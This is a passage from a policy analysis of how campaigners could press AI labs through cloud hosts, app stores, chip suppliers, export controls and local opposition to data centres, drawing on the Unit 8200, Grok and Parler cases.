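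Under Johnston's rule, a clause like this raises the ask cost, because a company that gives in also has to pay for breaking the contract. Campaigners therefore need to act before the company signs, or when the contract comes up for renewal. They could ask cloud providers to promise never to sign away the right to enforce their own terms. The promise would cost a provider little with most customers, but a government that wants such a clause could buy from a provider that hasn't made it.

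The contract may not be the whole explanation. EFF clearly thinks Google and Amazon could do more, and nobody had published evidence as damning about their Israeli customers as about Unit 8200. Still, the comparison suggests campaigners should find out what the contract allows before deciding which host to press.

### Apple and Grok

Around the start of 2026, users of X, Elon Musk's social network, discovered that the chatbot Grok would undress people in photographs. UltraViolet's *Coalition of 28 Digital Rights, Child Safety, and Women’s Rights Organizations* (2026), a letter to Apple from a women's-rights group and its allies, cites a count of about 6,700 sexualised images an hour on X over one day. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, gives an estimate of 3 million in 11 days, 23,000 of them showing children. EPIC's figure is equivalent to more than 11,000 an hour, so the estimates don't match,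 but both describe abuse on a very large scale.

In early January three senators wrote to Apple and Google asking them to remove X and Grok from their app stores until Musk fixed the problem. On 14 January, 28 groups, including the Consumer Federation of America, ParentsTogether Action and the Midas Project, made a similar demand. Both letters relied on the stores' own rules. Apple's guidelines ban apps that contain "overtly sexual or pornographic material" or that people mainly use to objectify real people.

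Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X* adds a shrewder argument, that leaving Grok up would undermine the companies' claim that their stores are safer than downloading apps directly. Apple and Google use that claim, in court and in public, to justify their control over what people install. The senators also pointed out that both companies had quickly removed apps for reporting immigration raids when the Trump administration wanted them gone. Apple earns far more from its control of the App Store than it could ever earn from Grok, so the senators increased the pressure on Apple by threatening the more valuable business.

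Apple said nothing in public. In private, according to a letter it sent the senators on 30 January, it took four steps:

1. After complaints and news coverage, it told the teams behind X and Grok that both apps broke its rules, and demanded a plan for better moderation.
2. It rejected xAI's first update because the changes "didn't go far enough".
3. It accepted a revised version of X but rejected the next version of Grok, and warned that it might remove the app.
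4. It approved a later version of Grok, which it judged to have "substantially improved".

This became public only when NBC News obtained the letter in April. According to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*, the letter helps explain the confusing series of changes xAI announced in January. These included limiting image editing to paying users, restricting edits of photos of real people and blocking image generation in some countries.

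The images became much rarer on X, but when the letter came out, NBC News had documented dozens of new cases in the previous month, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store*. Some users had found ways around the restrictions.

### How much the letters achieved

Apple said it contacted xAI because of complaints and news coverage. The published extracts of its letter don't date each step, so it's unclear whether Apple had already acted when the senators wrote. The 28 groups' letter probably came too late to start the process, since xAI announced limits on editing photos of real people the same day.

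At the same time, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and California opened investigations. Apple emphasised its own threat in its account because it was writing to senators who had accused it of doing nothing. The threat was probably one of several reasons xAI gave way. The senators can claim more credit for the disclosure, which their letter apparently prompted, according to MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images*.

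Secrecy let Apple settle the matter without a public fight with Musk, whose companies were already suing it. In *Apple Threatened to Drop Elon Musk's Grok From App Store*, Leeman reports that Musk's companies accused Apple of unfairly dragging out Grok's reviews, which Apple denies. A public threat would also have invited campaigners to demand the same for other apps. But secrecy made the concession less useful to campaigners, who couldn't hold Apple to conditions they hadn't seen, and other developers learned nothing from xAI's treatment. The spillover in the formula for a target's value was close to zero until April.

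UltraViolet and its allies sent Google almost the same letter, citing the Google Play store's own ban on such content. No reply from Google has become public, and the app stayed on Google Play. Google may have pressed xAI privately, as Apple did, but there is no evidence of that. Removing Grok could have looked like an attack on a competitor to Google's own Gemini.

Campaigners then turned to officials who could force the stores to act. In May, 55 groups asked state attorneys general to sue Apple and Google over "nudify" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people. In July, San Francisco's city attorney sent both companies cease-and-desist letters about 13 such apps, as Tate (2026) reports in *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*. The senators questioned the companies again in November.

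*Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) reports that both companies' app stores still offered Grok in December. Sherman, who works for UltraViolet, cites an investigation that put the two companies' revenue from nudify apps at $3.9 billion. That figure probably includes a lot of revenue unrelated to fake nudes, because the category includes Grok, which most people use for other things.

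### What made the two companies act

Microsoft and Apple each had a rule that the customer was breaking, so campaigners could ask them to enforce it rather than adopt a new one. Outsiders had documented the breach. The demand concerned one customer, and other customers had no reason to fear the same treatment.

Enforcing the rule also cost the companies very little. In 2023 Microsoft expected Unit 8200 to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. Even $900 million would average $180 million a year, or about 0.06% of Microsoft's sales. Apple hasn't published its income from Grok. If iPhone users paid $200 million a year for it (an invented figure) and Apple kept 30%, its share would be about 0.014% of its sales.

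Neither company did everything campaigners wanted. Pi and colleagues likewise found that wins in disputes over AI were often partial or reversible. They advise campaigners to treat getting a concession carried out as a separate stage that needs its own pressure. The nudify campaign has had to do this since April.

Now suppose that campaigners ask Amazon or Google to stop hosting Anthropic until it accepts some safety measure. No campaign seems to have tried this. The conditions that helped in the earlier cases are mostly missing:

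| | Unit 8200 at Microsoft | Grok at Apple | Anthropic at Amazon or Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing rule | Ban on mass surveillance | Ban on sexual content and objectifying people | No known rule on how a lab must test or train its models |
| Evidence of a breach | Leaked documents and inside sources | Images posted on X | Mostly inside the lab |
| Business at stake | At most about $180 million a year | Small, though unpublished | Roughly $12 billion a year for Amazon and $18 billion for Google, plus their shares |
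| Result | Some services withdrawn | Private threat, then a changed app | Untested |

### When the host owns part of the lab

The yearly figures for Anthropic are its minimum commitments ($110 billion to Amazon and $121.3 billion to Google) divided by the years remaining. The yearly figure for Google alone is about 100 times the most that Unit 8200 could have been worth to Microsoft in a year.

If Anthropic is worth $900 billion, Amazon's stake in it is worth about $131 billion and Google's about $121 billion. Microsoft said in October 2025 that it held about 27% of OpenAI, a share that later funding rounds have presumably reduced, and that OpenAI had agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

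Computing power is scarce, so a cloud provider that cut off a lab could probably replace the lost rent by leasing the chips to somebody else. It couldn't as easily replace the loss on its shares in the lab. If losing a host took a tenth off Anthropic's value, Google would lose about $12 billion and Amazon about $13 billion, whichever of the two had stopped hosting it.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have a further reason to hesitate, because they sell their own models in competition with the labs they host. If one of them cut off a lab, the lab would probably claim that the host was using safety as an excuse to hurt a rival. Musk's lawsuit against Apple shows how readily companies make such accusations.

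Ownership matters much less if campaigners ask for something cheap, and it may even help them. Suppose a disaster would halve Anthropic's value, and outside testing lowered the yearly chance of it by 0.1 percentage points. That would be worth about $60 million a year to Google (half of $121 billion, divided by 1,000). A shareholder could therefore want the tests out of self-interest. If campaigners ask Google to make Anthropic publish its test results, they are asking it to protect its investment, which would not be true if they asked it to switch Anthropic off.

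One advantage of targeting Apple's app store over cloud providers is that Apple isn't known to own a stake in a leading lab. But removing ChatGPT would hurt Apple far more than removing Grok, because many people would be furious and some would buy a different phone. The threat of removal would also hurt labs unequally, because OpenAI depends much more on consumers than Anthropic does. Even against OpenAI the threat is limited, since people could still use ChatGPT through a web browser.

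### What a cloud provider can see

A cloud provider can't enforce a rule against a lab unless it can detect a breach. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim, Tim Fist and colleagues, examined whether governments could use cloud providers as regulators of AI development, somewhat as they use banks to catch money launderers. The paper gives the providers four jobs: protecting AI systems from theft, keeping records, verifying what customers are doing and acting against those who break the rules.

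Heim and colleagues argue that a host already has most of the information it needs to estimate how much computing a customer has done, without reading the customer's files. The calculation is simple:

*operations = chips × operations per second × share of time in use × seconds*

If a lab rents 25,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and keeps them busy 40% of the time, it will do 10²⁶ operations in 10 million seconds, or about 116 days. California's SB 53 covers developers that use more than that. The cloud provider knows from its billing records how many chips the lab rented and for how long. Even if it doesn't know how busy the chips were, it knows the total can't exceed 2.5 × 10²⁶.

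A cloud provider can often tell what kind of work its chips are doing. When a lab trains a large model, thousands of chips constantly exchange data with each other, and little of it leaves the building. When a finished model answers customers, requests come in from outside and rise and fall with the time of day. Reinforcement learning makes the two harder to tell apart, because the model produces huge numbers of answers during training.

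A cloud provider is better placed than almost any other outsider to check whether a company has kept a promise to stop large training runs. It is much less able to tell whether a model is dangerous, because its bills don't show how well the model was tested.

The Microsoft case shows how reluctant a host may be to inspect a customer's files. Neither the company nor its lawyers opened the ministry's files. They relied on financial records, emails, internal documents and measures of the ministry's storage and AI use. Information about what the files contained came from journalists. A lab would object even more strongly to a host reading its files, because its model weights and methods are trade secrets and the host is often a competitor. Campaigners who want a host to act will probably need evidence from the lab's own staff, or a contract that requires the lab to share its test results.

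Cloud providers can also see only what happens on their own machines. If a lab splits its training between two providers, each sees only part of it. Google, Meta and xAI train mostly in their own data centres. A campaign aimed at cloud providers would therefore have little effect on xAI, which has one of the worst safety records, though app stores can still put pressure on it.

### How easily a lab could move

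If one host refuses a customer, the customer can go to another. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with Trump's supporters, and Apple and Google removed its app. Parler was back online with a different host in about five weeks. Apple readmitted the app that spring after Parler changed its moderation, much as it later did with Grok.

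Unit 8200 could leave even faster because it mainly needed storage. A single connection carrying 100 gigabits a second could move 11,500 terabytes in 11 days. According to The Decoder, Israeli defence units have since moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google, and the ministry wants a smaller contract with Microsoft when the current one ends in late 2026. Microsoft's refusal therefore sent business to Amazon and Google, which had both promised not to refuse it.

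Moving a frontier lab to another cloud provider is harder. Anthropic already uses several clouds, so it could shift some of its customers' requests between them within days. But no rival host is likely to have hundreds of thousands of spare chips for a big training run. Google and Amazon also supply Anthropic with their own chips, and engineers would have to adapt its software before it could train on a different kind. If one large host refused to serve Anthropic, the lab might lose several months.

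Losing several months would be a serious threat to a lab in a race, as Harris argued, and the threat might win a moderate demand. One provider's refusal wouldn't stop the lab for good unless the other big hosts refused too. Cloud providers meet only some of the five conditions for a working chokepoint, and if they agreed to cut off a lab, they could face the same competition-law problems as Brazil's soy traders.

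### Asking for the rule first

Campaigners against Microsoft and Apple could point to existing rules, but AI safety campaigners would have to persuade a company to adopt a new one. Cloud marketplaces, which bring in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue, are a sensible place to start. A cloud provider could require every lab that sells through its marketplace to publish a safety framework, warn the provider before weakening it and share the results of outside tests.

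Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already do much of this, so their hosts would lose almost no business by adopting the rule. For the same reason, the rule would be weak at first. It would be most useful later, when a lab broke it and campaigners could quote a written condition. Once one of the three big hosts agreed, campaigners could press the other two to match it, as animal-welfare groups did with French supermarkets after Carrefour agreed.

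Microsoft is the best first target. It now promises closer checks before it signs national-security contracts, and it could apply similar checks to labs. Its employees can also anonymously report breaches of its policies on developing and deploying technology, through a channel called Trusted Technology Review. If those policies included a condition about AI safety, employees could use the channel to report a lab that ignored it.

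## Chip suppliers and data-centre sites as targets

Microsoft and the other cloud providers can rent out only the chips they can get. Outside China, nearly all advanced chips come from TSMC's factories, and TSMC can't make them without ASML's machines. If persuaded, a chip supplier could therefore do more than any other company to stop a lab from training its next model. So far only governments have made suppliers refuse customers on a large scale. Local groups have targeted the data centres where the chips are installed.

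### Who could replace Nvidia, TSMC or ASML?

Chip supply is far more concentrated than the cloud market, which scores 1,410 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. ASML's monopoly on extreme ultraviolet scanners gives that market the maximum score of 10,000. TSMC's 90% share of advanced packaging and Nvidia's 86% share of accelerators alone contribute about 8,100 and 7,400 points to their markets' scores.

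New suppliers can't appear quickly. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the supply chain as highly inelastic, meaning that production can't rise much even if buyers offer more money. ASML took about two decades to turn its scanner from a research project into a product that factories could rely on.

Nvidia is the easiest of the three to do without, because some of its customers design their own chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its own chips, called TPUs. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) calls Google's chip programme the most mature of any big cloud company's. Google could keep training Gemini if Nvidia refused to sell to it. Anthropic also has some protection, because it rents Google's and Amazon's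 chips as well as using Nvidia's.

TSMC makes chips for Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, so its refusal to make AI chips would affect all four. Targeting ASML would be less precise, because the scanners that print AI chips also print phone processors.

### Nvidia as a campaign target

Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, and $107.6 billion of it came from data centres. Everything else, including graphics cards for gamers, brought in $8.2 billion. If a boycott cut those other sales by a tenth, Nvidia would lose 0.7% of its revenue.

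A few buyers account for most of the spending on AI chips. Two customers that Nvidia didn't name accounted for 39% of its sales in one quarter of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Greenpeace put pressure on Cargill through a big customer, McDonald's, which could do without soy from cleared rainforest. Nvidia's big customers want more chips, and most of them train models themselves, so they have no reason to ask Nvidia to sell less. They may be more willing to support limits on sales to their rivals. In 2025 Microsoft backed a bill that Nvidia opposed, which would have made chip makers serve American buyers before Chinese ones. That self-interest could help a campaign for tighter export rules, but not one that wanted Microsoft to get fewer chips.

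Refusing to supply any AI data centres would cost Nvidia about $1.2 billion a day in sales. The boycotted companies King studied lost an average of half a percent of their share price. At the $5 trillion valuation Nvidia first reached in October 2025, the same fall would be $25 billion, or about three weeks of those sales. Campaigners would have to do far more damage than a typical boycott before Nvidia's managers considered such a refusal.

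Nvidia also knows little about how its chips are used. It sells many of them to server makers such as Dell and Foxconn, which build machines for customers who may rent them to another company. Unlike a cloud provider, Nvidia has only its sales records, which don't show whether a chip is training a frontier model or forecasting the weather.

Chip suppliers therefore meet the first condition for a working chokepoint better than Brazil's soy traders did. They also meet the second for most buyers, who have no quick substitute. But suppliers can't easily detect a breach, and they have no reason of their own to act.

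The marches and hunger strikes of 2025 and 2026 were mostly outside labs, and November's lawsuit named five AI developers but none of the three big chip suppliers. These actions provide no evidence of how Nvidia would respond to a campaign aimed at it.

### Chip-related asks, from cheap to ruinous

A chip supplier can do several useful things without giving up its main business, such as checking where its chips are, which would make them harder to smuggle.

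The check uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply takes *t* milliseconds:

*distance ≤ 200 × t / 2 kilometres*

If a chip replies to a server within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,000 kilometres of that server. A slow reply is less informative, since the chip could be far away or the network could be busy. A buyer who claims to keep chips in Malaysia should be able to produce fast replies to a server in Singapore, and should have to explain why if it never does.

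In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built software of this kind, which customers could choose to install. Campaigners could ask Nvidia to make the check compulsory. The engineering would cost little by Nvidia's standards, but the company could lose more money if customers objected. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its chips contained tracking features, and Nvidia publicly denied that they had back doors or kill switches.

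Campaigns could also ask Nvidia to screen its customers, which it could afford to do. Nvidia would check who will actually use the chips before shipping them, much as a bank checks who owns an account. The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, shows why this matters. It bought roughly $2 billion of Nvidia's products, and American officials investigated whether it was helping Chinese companies get around export rules. Nvidia said it had found no sign that chips had been diverted. CBS News was still covering the case in late 2026, in *A look at the investigations involving Nvidia, Jensen Huang and Megaspeed*.

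Nvidia could also screen for safety by accepting large orders only from labs that publish a safety framework and follow it. This could matter most for xAI, which trains on Nvidia chips, because cloud providers have little influence over it. Nvidia signed the Seoul commitments, but they cover only its own models.

If chip suppliers reported their large buyers, a government or the public would know who has enough chips for a very big training run. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked, required companies to report computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, equivalent to 100,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵. Buyers may want to keep their orders secret, but Epoch AI already estimates chip sales from public evidence, so some of this information is available anyway. A buyer could split its order among several companies to stay below the threshold.

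Refusing to sell chips would cost Nvidia more than a campaign's other requests, though the cost depends on whom it refuses. If Nvidia refused a single lab while chips were scarce, it would lose few sales because other buyers would take the chips that lab would have bought. The lab could still rent Nvidia chips from a cloud provider, unless the cloud providers refused too. It could also sue, claiming that a dominant supplier was choosing which labs succeed.

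| Ask | Cost to Nvidia | What it would achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Check chips' locations | Some engineering, possibly sales in China | Smuggling becomes harder |
| Screen customers | Staff time and a few lost orders | Fewer chips reach hidden users; labs could face a safety condition |
| Report large buyers | Some customers' goodwill | Governments know who could train the biggest models |
| Refuse one lab | Few sales while chips are scarce, but legal risk | The lab is delayed until it can rent elsewhere |
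| Refuse all frontier training | Much of its main revenue | Most large training outside Google eventually stalls |

The first three demands would make a later rule enforceable, because a government that wants to limit large training runs has to know where the chips are. They wouldn't make any model safer by themselves, so the benefit of winning one would probably depend on a law that may never pass.

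### Export controls

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* explains why governments find chips easier to control than data or algorithms. Large AI data centres are hard to hide, a seller can keep chips from a particular buyer, and computing power is easy to measure. Training methods are harder to control because a researcher can memorise one and take it to another company.

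Governments have mostly used the second of these properties. From 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, kept ASML from sending its most advanced scanners to China. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department stopped Nvidia from selling its best AI chips there without a licence. Nvidia designed weaker versions to fit the limits, and the department tightened the rules a year later.

A supplier can act quickly when the law backs a demand, as TSMC did in 2024. TSMC learned that a chip it had made for Sophgo, a Chinese designer, matched one in a processor from Huawei, which was under US sanctions. It stopped supplying Sophgo and told the US government. In Johnston's terms, the law had made keeping the customer more expensive than losing it.

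The US has since tightened and loosened the rules. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of stock and orders. The administration relented that summer, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied the president. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the much stronger H200, with the government taking 25% of the proceeds. A rule in January 2026 added conditions, including independent testing in the United States and customer screening by Chinese buyers. US licences therefore already include one of the campaign demands that suppliers could more easily meet.

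Export controls were still a political issue at the end of 2026. Huang resigned in November and returned 11 days later. *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy* (Betz, 2026) reports that he then faced questions in Congress about export controls and the scandal around his resignation.

This may be a good time to make a modest demand of Nvidia, because earlier campaigns benefited when their targets had damaged reputations or faced unfriendly regulators. But the evidence about reputations comes mostly from companies whose customers could boycott them, so it applies only loosely to Nvidia.

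Export controls are an imperfect precedent for safety campaigners because their main purpose is to hold back China's armed forces and AI industry. They don't require American labs to test anything, and may help those labs by weakening their Chinese rivals. But they do show that chip suppliers can turn away customers without collapsing. Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than doubled in the year to October 2026, with the controls in place.

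### How much local opposition has stopped

Running chips takes a building and a lot of electricity, so local governments and utility regulators have a say in data-centre projects. Opponents of data centres have used this to win more often than most boycotts do. Three organisations keep counts, but they use different measures.

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, counts delays as well as cancellations. Its 2025 figures come from Fortune (2026), its first-quarter 2026 figures from its own *Q1 2026*, and its second-quarter figures from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance*. Relae, a climate company, counts projects that community opposition stopped, according to Johnson's *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (2026). Heatmap Pro, a research service, counts cancellations after sustained local opposition, and its totals come from Heatmap News'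 *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026).

| Period | Counted by | What happened | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or stalled | 48 | $156 billion |
| January–March 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| April–June 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| July–September 2026 | Relae | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |
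| July–September 2026 | Heatmap Pro | Cancelled | Not given | About $130 billion |

Heatmap Pro's total is twice Relae's for the same three months. Heatmap thinks its figure is still too low, because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned spending. But some planned investments may not happen, and some developers propose a site before they have a tenant. The number of projects is probably a better guide than the dollar totals, and the rows should not be added together.

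Heatmap found that about half of the data-centre projects that met local backlash in 2026 were cancelled, whereas boycotts succeeded between 22% and 37% of the time in the samples described earlier. Councils account for much of the difference. Of Relae's 16 projects, local governments formally denied seven and stopped four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). Refusing a permit means giving up some future tax revenue, but a councillor who grants it may lose the next election.

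Opponents can also win on procedural grounds. In Prince William County, Virginia, developers planned a 22-million-square-foot data-centre complex called the Digital Gateway beside a Civil War battlefield. A court voided the rezonings in a dispute over whether the county had given proper public notice. One of the two developers, QTS, ended the project in July 2026, according to All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia’s future* (2026).

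### What the neighbours object to

Water was the most common complaint about data centres in 2025, coming up in over 40% of the cases that Heatmap Pro reviewed. CRE Daily's *Data Center Cancellations Spike on Local Pushback* lists energy use, higher electricity prices and noise after it. Uptime Institute's *UII UPDATE 472* (2026) adds air pollution, tax breaks and the small number of local jobs. It also cites a Politico poll in which support for a new local data centre would halve if the centre added $10 to monthly energy bills.

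*The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, found similar worries about electricity. One person compared an 800-megawatt campus to a new city that would use nearly five times as much electricity as all the local homes, businesses and public buildings. Of the posts against data centres, 31 (12.8%) concerned political opposition, including some about Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a nationwide pause in construction, which he said would give democracy time to catch up.

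Most of these complaints are about the building and would apply equally to a data centre that had nothing to do with AI. That helps explain why the opponents win, since noise from a nearby data centre is a more tangible harm than an uncontrollable model. It also means a developer can often satisfy the opponents without changing anything about AI.

### Where the blocked projects went

Daniel Aldrich, a professor at Northeastern University, thinks that developers who meet organised resistance "don't stop building: They relocate". The individual cases partly support this.

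The city council of Tucson, Arizona, rejected Project Blue, a huge data centre, in August 2025. Arizona Luminaria (2025) found records of three other sites the project had considered, and the city manager said the developers had several options outside Tucson. By December the project was close to final approval from the surrounding county, with air cooling instead of the water cooling that had angered residents. But Amazon, the planned operator, had withdrawn after that switch (Axios, *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County*, 2025), so the developer needed a new customer.

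Microsoft dropped a data-centre site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, but immediately said it would look for another in the same area (Microsoft, *Village of Caledonia datacenter project overview*). Palm Beach County, Florida, refused to let Project Tango expand into a large AI data centre, but construction continued under approvals from 2016 (Lopez, 2026, *Palm Beach County denies Project Tango expansion*). Amazon, by contrast, gave up four planned facilities in Northern Virginia, and the land will go to housing and other uses (Tom's Hardware, *Amazon bows to local backlash over AI data centers*). Amazon could still build the same capacity elsewhere.

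The national totals don't show a slowdown. Fortune reports that in May 2026 Moody's, a credit-rating agency, raised its forecast of capital spending by six big cloud companies to $785 billion for the year and nearly $1 trillion for 2027. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks construction by satellite, argues that reports of widespread delays in 2026 are badly exaggerated. Spending might have risen even faster without the opposition, but a count of cancelled projects can't show whether it would have.

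Developers may find it harder to move data centres elsewhere. According to the University of Florida, New York passed the first statewide moratorium and at least 15 states have considered one, though the measures failed in New Hampshire and Wisconsin and Maine's governor vetoed another. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes local and state governments adopting restrictions before anyone has proposed a project. If enough places refuse, developers will lose the easy alternative that ranchers had when one slaughterhouse turned them away. Companies can still build abroad, and OpenAI already has a large project in Abu Dhabi.

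The local groups could be useful allies for safety campaigners who want a halt, because they have many members and votes and often win, but the alliance would last only as long as both sides wanted the same thing. A developer can meet most of the neighbours' demands by paying for new power lines, switching to quieter cooling and moving two counties away. The lab that rents the building can then train the same model there a year later.
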